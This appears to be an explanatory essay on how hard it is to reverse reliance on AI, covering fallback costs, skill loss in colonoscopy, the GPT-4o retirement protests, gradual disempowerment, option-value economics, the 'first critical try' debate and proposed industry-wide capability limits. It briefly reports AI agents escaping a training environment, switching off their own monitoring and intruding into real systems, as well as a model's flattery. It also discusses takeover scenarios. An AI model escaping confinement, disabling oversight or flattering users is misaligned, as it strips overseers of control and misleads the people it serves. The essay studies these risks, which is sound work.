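| 1 | 32 | $0.6 million | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| 2 | 24 | $1.2 million | $2 million | $0.8 million |
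| 3 | 16 | $1.8 million | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| 4 | 8 | $2.4 million | $2 million | −$0.4 million |
| 5 | 0 | $3 million | $2 million | −$1 million |

The cost of going back exceeds the benefit after three years and four months, but nothing unusual happens that day. Eight people leave that year, as in every other year, and the company monitors the AI system but not its own ability to manage without it. If the wrong refusals are discovered in year 2, the company can afford to go back, but if they are discovered in year 4, keeping the system is cheaper. After year 5 nobody is left to train the replacements, so the real cost is probably higher than the figure in the table.

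The result also depends on whose losses count. If refused customers lose a further $1.5 million that the company never repays, going back would still be a net gain for everyone combined in year 5, well after it has stopped being profitable for the company.

### Whether doctors lose skills

Some of the most direct evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

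The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and an association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not assign procedures at random, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could explain the result. For example, if the doctors tended to use AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer.

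A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

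| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

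The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to a sudden outage, when doctors must work without AI the same day, and the Norwegian result to a permanent withdrawal.

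All the doctors in both studies had learned to work without AI first, so neither study can show what happens to people who never do. If a hospital stopped teaching the unaided method, doctors who trained there would have no earlier skill to recover.

### Users who want the old system back

Users can also make it harder to withdraw a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning." The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as usually people-pleasing and reports that some users had grown attached to it. OpenAI had already rolled back the model's most flattering update in April 2025.

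*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost companion, not a reasoned judgement of what the new model could do. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem.

Attachment was one of several reasons users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other users had built their work around the model and lost it without notice, or resented losing the choice. The posts come from people who joined a protest, so we can't tell from them how common these feelings were among all users.

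OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in their customised assistants until 3 April. The notice and the extra time probably helped, but most users had already switched to other models.

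The GPT-4o episode shows that user protests can make a company restore a model it meant to retire. OpenAI had replaced the model as a product decision, so the episode doesn't prove that users could block an urgent safety recall. In a recall, the users most attached to a harmful model might also be the ones it was harming most.

### Organisations that cannot switch

An organisation can keep the legal right to stop an AI system, and physical access to it, yet have no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this weakens control without removing anyone's formal authority. For example, a hospital manager may be allowed to switch off the system that schedules operations, but will hesitate if nobody can produce tomorrow's schedule without it.

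Many firms buy access to AI models through cloud providers. In 2025 the UK's competition authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied, but the authority also found technical and commercial barriers to switching, including fees for moving data out. Changing only the model behind an application can be much easier than changing cloud provider.

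Even switching between models from the same supplier can take time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers temporary access to selected older models for organisations whose work relies on them. A supplier can't always give customers this extra time. When export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, its customers lost the model for 19 days.

Users can be locked in to a product even if it is no better than the alternatives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that lock-in often comes from money already spent, routines and the need to coordinate with others. A company may keep an AI system it would no longer choose, simply because its customers' systems are built to work with it.

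### Society as a whole

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same process could remove humanity's ability to direct its own future. People influence economies and governments deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate and listen to them.

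If AI systems did most of the work, governments would depend less on their citizens and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to one that lives on oil revenue. No AI system would have to seek power for this to happen. Companies would replace people because their competitors had done so, and governments would do the same to keep up with other countries. People would also invest less in learning skills they expected AI to take over, so human ability could decline before AI systems were ready to replace it.

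Fixing one part of this problem could make another part worse. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be less poor, but they would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. The economy might grow quickly throughout, making people's loss of influence harder to notice. At the extreme, people could lose access to land, energy and food.

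*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible earlier stage in which people who work with AI compete with people who don't, before AI systems compete with people directly. If the people working with AI produce more but their work reflects human values less faithfully, the change could begin while humans still hold the jobs.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The decisive route is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The accumulative route is a series of smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses leave countries divided and fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and governments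 that no longer trust each other can't organise a response.

Her route ends in a visible collapse, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe may never include one, so the remedies differ. Spare power stations and working communications would help against her blackout, but they would not help citizens whose government no longer needs them.

She answers two objections. The first is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. That makes a global crisis more plausible, but societies recovered from Covid-19. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the complexity is real and says it requires monitoring across sectors, with regulators sharing what they find. This is a good reason to try monitoring, but she leaves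 open where the critical thresholds lie, and without them a regulator can't tell when to act.

Nobody has measured how likely either account is, and the loss-of-control study by Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out.

### Would people correct it in time?

People have escaped earlier dependencies. In the early 2000s more than 90% of web users browsed with Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but within about a decade newer browsers had overtaken it. After Britain's 2010 election, the new government scrapped the national identity card scheme and destroyed its register. Only about 15,000 people held a card, so reversing the scheme was far easier than it would have been once banks and hospitals relied on it.

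Kulveit and colleagues reply that past societies still relied on people, which gave people influence and limited how badly a system could treat them. They also see competition as part of the cause. A new company may break one AI supplier's hold on its customers, but if it wins by employing even fewer people, it deepens the dependence on AI. Competition therefore helps customers avoid being stuck with one supplier, but does little to keep society able to manage without AI.

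Jedlička objects that both accounts treat people as onlookers. He says they include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could slow the process, such as organised resistance. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers, who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects countries with different laws and institutions to follow different paths. If so, some could keep alternatives that others lose.

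This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. But the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and the writers had influence because the studios needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of influence, and say AI surveillance could help governments stop protests early.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay its author calls "very rough", argues instead that even if wages disappeared, some people would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax AI income. It adds that the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could coordinate to keep control, with honest AI advisers to warn them. The author guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what people intend, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

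Formal ownership doesn't guarantee control, though. British governments act in the King's name, but he doesn't decide what they do. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone at the time. The essay also accepts that most people could lose influence while a few owners kept theirs, in which case everyone else would still lose the ability to change course.

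Its most practical argument is that most of the work can wait, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help solve it. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* argues that people often accept the economic argument but avoid its implications for governments and culture. That may explain some of the disagreement, but it doesn't answer the case for waiting. Waiting is safe only if people will still be able to act later. The insurer had years to notice its mistake, but by year 4 it could no longer afford the remedy.

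Governments could start with inexpensive measurements that don't commit them to anything. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major company decisions they make.

### Keeping a fallback alive

A fallback, meaning the people, skills or older systems that can do the work without the AI system, needs regular use and a budget. The insurer has five main ways to maintain one:

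| Choice | What the insurer does | What it costs | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without the system | Keeps eight assessors who decide claims unaided one day a week and do other work on the other four | About $128,000 a year at a salary of $80,000 | Eight people can't handle every claim |
| A second supplier | Sends a tenth of its claims to a rival's AI system | A second set of connections and tests, and perhaps a lost discount | Faults that both systems share |
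| Portable data | Keeps its records, instructions and test cases in formats a rival's system can read | Staff time, and some of the supplier's special features | Skills that people have lost |
| A sunset date | Stops using the system after two years unless managers renew their approval | A full review every two years | Managers who renew without thinking |
| Trial withdrawal | Works without AI for one day, twice a year | Delays, overtime and perhaps more mistakes | An outage that lasts for months |

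The law can make it cheaper to change course in some cases. The EU's Data Act, for example, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a rival and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for the switch.

Airlines have long had to keep people ready to take over from automation. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared people are when they eventually have to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew let the plane stall, and all 228 people on board died. The accident had several causes, but it drew attention to how little practice pilots had at flying by hand at high altitude. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

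The kind of practice matters too. In a 2014 study by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to read the instruments and control the plane was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. By analogy, the insurer's assessors should investigate some claims from the beginning, because checking the AI system's decisions would not exercise the same judgement.

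A trial withdrawal tests the whole organisation, including whether staff can find the old forms and whether the phone lines can handle the calls. It also helps managers better estimate the effects of going back. Because a trial can do harm, it should start small, at a quiet time, and with a rule for ending it early. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of procedures with AI and 36.3% afterwards without it. The patients differed between the two phases, but if AI caused the whole gap, working without it led the doctors to miss polyps in about three patients in every 100. A hospital could reduce the number of missed polyps by having a second doctor watch.

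The sunset date has to come early enough to leave a real choice. At two years, the insurer still has 24 trained assessors, and going back would bring a net gain of $0.8 million. A review at four years would come too late. Managers should therefore base the date on how quickly the fallback is decaying, which may put it well before the end of the supplier's contract.

A country can preserve human roles by, for example, requiring people to make certain decisions or taxing AI income to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that these measures reduce AI's benefits, and that the larger the reduction, the stronger the incentive to evade them. A country that adopts them alone may also fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps whose success will depend on international coordination.

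## How much to give up to keep mistakes correctable

Every limit on AI has a price, whoever imposes it. An approval step takes staff time, and a staged release makes most customers wait for a product that usually works. For a remedy such as a rollback, the most an operator should pay is

**chance of failure × (loss without the remedy − loss with it)**

Suppose the clinic's IT supplier thinks an update has a 2% chance of a serious fault. Repairing the fault by hand would cost $400,000, but only $50,000 if the old version is ready to reload. Keeping the old version ready is worth up to 0.02 × $350,000 = $7,000, so the supplier should do it for $3,000 but not for $10,000.

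This calculation assumes that the supplier will release the update either way. The supplier could instead wait until it knows more, and economists have a way to value that option.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit calculations favour irreversible choices too much when knowledge will improve. Arrow and Fisher's example was the decision whether to develop a natural area. An owner who waits can still build if the area turns out to matter less than people thought, but an owner who builds can't undo it if the area turns out to matter more. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, called option value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

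Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe, and has a 10% chance of being harmful.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release it now, with no way back | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 | −2 |
| Never release it | | 0 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, and release it only if it is safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Release it now, and withdraw it after a loss of 20 if it is harmful | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 | 16 |

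Being able to withdraw the system raises the value of releasing it immediately from −2 to 16, a gain of 18. But a sensible company without that ability would wait, which is worth 9, so it should give up at most 7 to get it.

Option value matters most when an irreversible release looks profitable. If the chance of harm is 6%, releasing the system now is worth 6.8, so a manager who checks only for a positive return would release it, even though waiting is worth 9.4. With these numbers, an immediate irreversible release is the better choice only if the chance of harm is below about 4.8%.

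The figure of 16 also assumes that the withdrawal works. If it fails half the time, the release is worth only 7, and waiting is better. The company needs to be at least 61% sure that the withdrawal will work before relying on it, so it has good reason to test the plan first.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting was worth 9 because the company learned the truth. Real tests miss things. If the tests miss too many harmful systems, waiting and then releasing whatever passes is worse than never releasing anything. The larger the possible loss, the better the tests have to be:

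| Loss if the system is harmful | Share of harmful systems the tests must catch |
|---|---|
| 200 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 95.5% |
| 20,000 | 99.55% |

Some harms appear only when a technology is in use, so more laboratory testing would not reveal them. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The insurer that replaced its claims assessors faced this dilemma.

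Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice helps people choose between two products, but it helps less when the only version available is hard to withdraw.

### Two economic models with opposite advice

Economists disagree about whether society should adopt AI slowly, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms.

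Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have already switched cannot go back, and the damage is greater if the technology is more powerful. People learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, no matter how few sectors use the technology.

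In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it takes almost 60 years.

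It may make sense for a better technology to spread more slowly, because the possible damage grows as the technology improves. When most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses little of their total value.

The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year and assume that the damage in a stuck sector lasts forever. A permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year then counts as about 71 times the first year's loss, and one that grows by 3.8% as 500 times. If people could repair the damage after a decade, the case for such long delays would be much weaker. When the damage is smaller than the benefits, the model gives the opposite result, and a faster-improving technology should spread faster.

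Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the harm. A tax on its use could correct this if each sector's rate matched the expected harm to others. Regulators could also let low-risk sectors decide when to adopt it and make high-risk sectors wait. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions and note that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse.

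*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harm becomes apparent only when AI is used. In its two-period model, wider adoption in the first period makes discovering the harm more likely.

Suppose AI brings 10 in each period if it is safe and loses 20 in each period if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 40%. Full adoption for one period has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, but it shows people whether the AI is harmful, which they would not learn by waiting. If they can then abandon a harmful system, the second period has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, for a total of 4 over both periods.

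A trial can be justified even when adoption can't be reversed, because people learn from using AI. If the chance of harm is 35%, adopting AI everywhere is worth −1 and never adopting it is worth 0. Adopting it in half the economy first, and extending it only if no harm appears, is worth 1. If the system is harmful, the trial has a 50% chance of revealing that while only half the economy is stuck with it.

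Gans compares adoption in the first period with what people would choose if they could not learn anything. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn | If they can go back | If they cannot go back |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory, as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

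Both models can be right about different harms from the same system. Laboratory tests can show a developer before release whether an AI system can break into computers. OpenAI's release tests did not reveal how much GPT-4o flattered people, and the effects over months of use would have been even harder to test in advance. Gans's argument is also weaker for harms that stay hidden, because he assumes that full adoption reveals the truth within one period. A backdoor or a gradual loss of skill could go unnoticed for much longer.

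*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It assumes that a technology cannot shrink once it has grown, and that the company developing it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best guarantee against a bad outcome by capping how far the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. A company stays below the cap only when it sees a reason for caution, and the public benefits from that caution too.

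The proof does not show how fast the cap should rise in practice. It also requires a regulator that can measure the technology's level and enforce the cap, and nobody can yet do either for the whole AI industry.

### What delay costs

Delaying a system can harm people who would have benefited from it. Suppose a system for reading hospital scans would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. Delaying its release by three months for more tests would lead to about 250 deaths. If a faulty version would kill 5,000 people before anyone withdrew it, the extra tests would save lives on average only if they cut the chance of releasing one by more than five percentage points.

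OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives medical treatments, scientific discovery and defence against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building smarter AI. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a sudden acceleration in AI could make the transition more expensive, for example for workers who have to change jobs, and that laws and regulators might not keep up. Some of the money that a delay seems to lose would therefore have gone towards dealing with the disruption from a faster transition.

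The comparison stops being useful when the possible loss is human extinction. Almost any delay then looks worthwhile if it lowers the risk even slightly, so the answer depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim about extinction needs both evidence of extreme harm and an explanation of why people could not intervene, adapt or survive somewhere. The sharpest dispute about advanced AI is over whether people could do any of these things.

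### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers will get only one chance with the system that matters most.

1. While AI systems are too weak to defeat humanity, people survive their failures and can learn from them.
2. At some point, developers will build a system that could defeat humanity if it tried.
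3. Developers will have tested their methods for alignment, meaning for making AI pursue the aims they intend, only on weaker systems. The stronger one will face a situation that no test could reproduce, because it really could win.
4. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them.

Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". Researchers may have made thousands of earlier attempts, but this is the first one where failure is fatal. He and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't bring the probe back if something breaks in space.

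Paul Christiano, who used to lead research on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agrees that people could not try again after a failure that killed everyone, but disagrees that they can learn little beforehand. He argues that researchers can create small versions of the expected failures, test remedies on them and use AI to speed up the work. He also expects AI to have changed the world a great deal before any system could overpower everyone, so people could first study systems that are only slightly weaker. Even so, in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

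| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from weaker systems | Methods that seemed to work will fail once a system can defeat people | Many of the lessons will carry over |
| Failures before the critical try | People will fix the symptoms and leave the cause | Failures will get worse by degrees and push people towards better methods |
| A failure of a system that could defeat humanity | Nobody survives to correct it | Fatal if it happens, but people can make it less likely by learning from earlier failures |

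The practical disagreement is about how well tests on weaker systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones. The larger the possible loss, the better the tests have to be. If everyone could die, even very good tests may not be good enough unless the chance of failure was already tiny. Christiano's reply is therefore more convincing as a case for learning as much as possible first than as a case for going ahead once the tests look good.

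OpenAI takes a position between the two. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, replies that AI has already changed suddenly several times and will do so again. He thinks many current trends in model behaviour could reverse once models are capable enough. If so, a long record of good behaviour would be a poor guide to the more capable systems that matter most.

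### What recent incidents can settle

People have been able to investigate every AI failure described so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's four intrusions into real systems. This fits Christiano's view that failures come in degrees. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect survivable failures from systems too weak to defeat anyone, so these incidents do little to show who is right. Any list of past incidents can also only include failures that someone survived to report.

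The incidents are better evidence on whether people learn from warnings, and that evidence is mixed. Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment. But OpenAI's agents switched off their own monitoring in October, and the company can't fully explain why.

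Companies can contain and study the failures of today's systems once they notice them. They have fixed particular faults faster than they have understood the causes, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict. None of this shows how a system would behave if it could outwit the people trying to stop it.

Developers can act before this dispute is settled. Both sides agree that moving to a system nobody could stop is different from the steps before it, so it makes sense to require much stronger evidence for that move than for an ordinary release.

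### Agreed limits for the whole industry

If only one company waits, the public may gain nothing. In the worked example, releasing the system irreversibly was worth −2 and waiting was worth 9. If a rival releases the same system anyway, the public still gets −2, and the company that waited has also lost its customers. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. This resembles a staged release, but for a whole industry's progress instead of one product. According to Constantin, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition may be hard to meet,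 because frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

An agreed limit needs a measure that every company can use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's own scores, although they help competitors see where it stands. Perplexity is

**perplexity = e^loss, where loss = the average of −ln(p)**

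and p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better.

Developers calculate this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and explaining three drawbacks. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them:

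- **The measure misses much of the progress.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.
- **Companies could cheat cheaply.** They could change the training in ways that make the score worse without making the model weaker.
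- **It could push companies towards riskier training.** They would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's own perplexity scores support the first objection, because they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress since then. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity useful as one measure among several, but he warns that scores are hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into pieces differently and uses different training data. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would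 appear at which score, so a limit on the score can't guarantee that models won't gain a particular dangerous ability.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among open-weight models that reason step by step, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a year under the limit would bring about six months of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the same would hold. Companies under a limit would probably work harder on the other kinds of training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

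A pause in pretraining could also make later progress more abrupt. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes, citing Anthropic's response, that companies could use the time to find better training methods. When the limit rose, the next models might then improve in one large jump, which a staged approach is meant to prevent.

Kaplan also wants developers to track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would bring the proposal closer to the cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which applies to the technology as a whole. The cap does not limit a company that can keep advancing in ways nobody measures.

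The proposal also leaves out details that a release plan for a single product would include. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen if one didn't. Outside checks matter most, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. Inspectors could start by running the same unpublished texts through every company's models, but they would still need access to unreleased models, which are most likely to pass a limit first.
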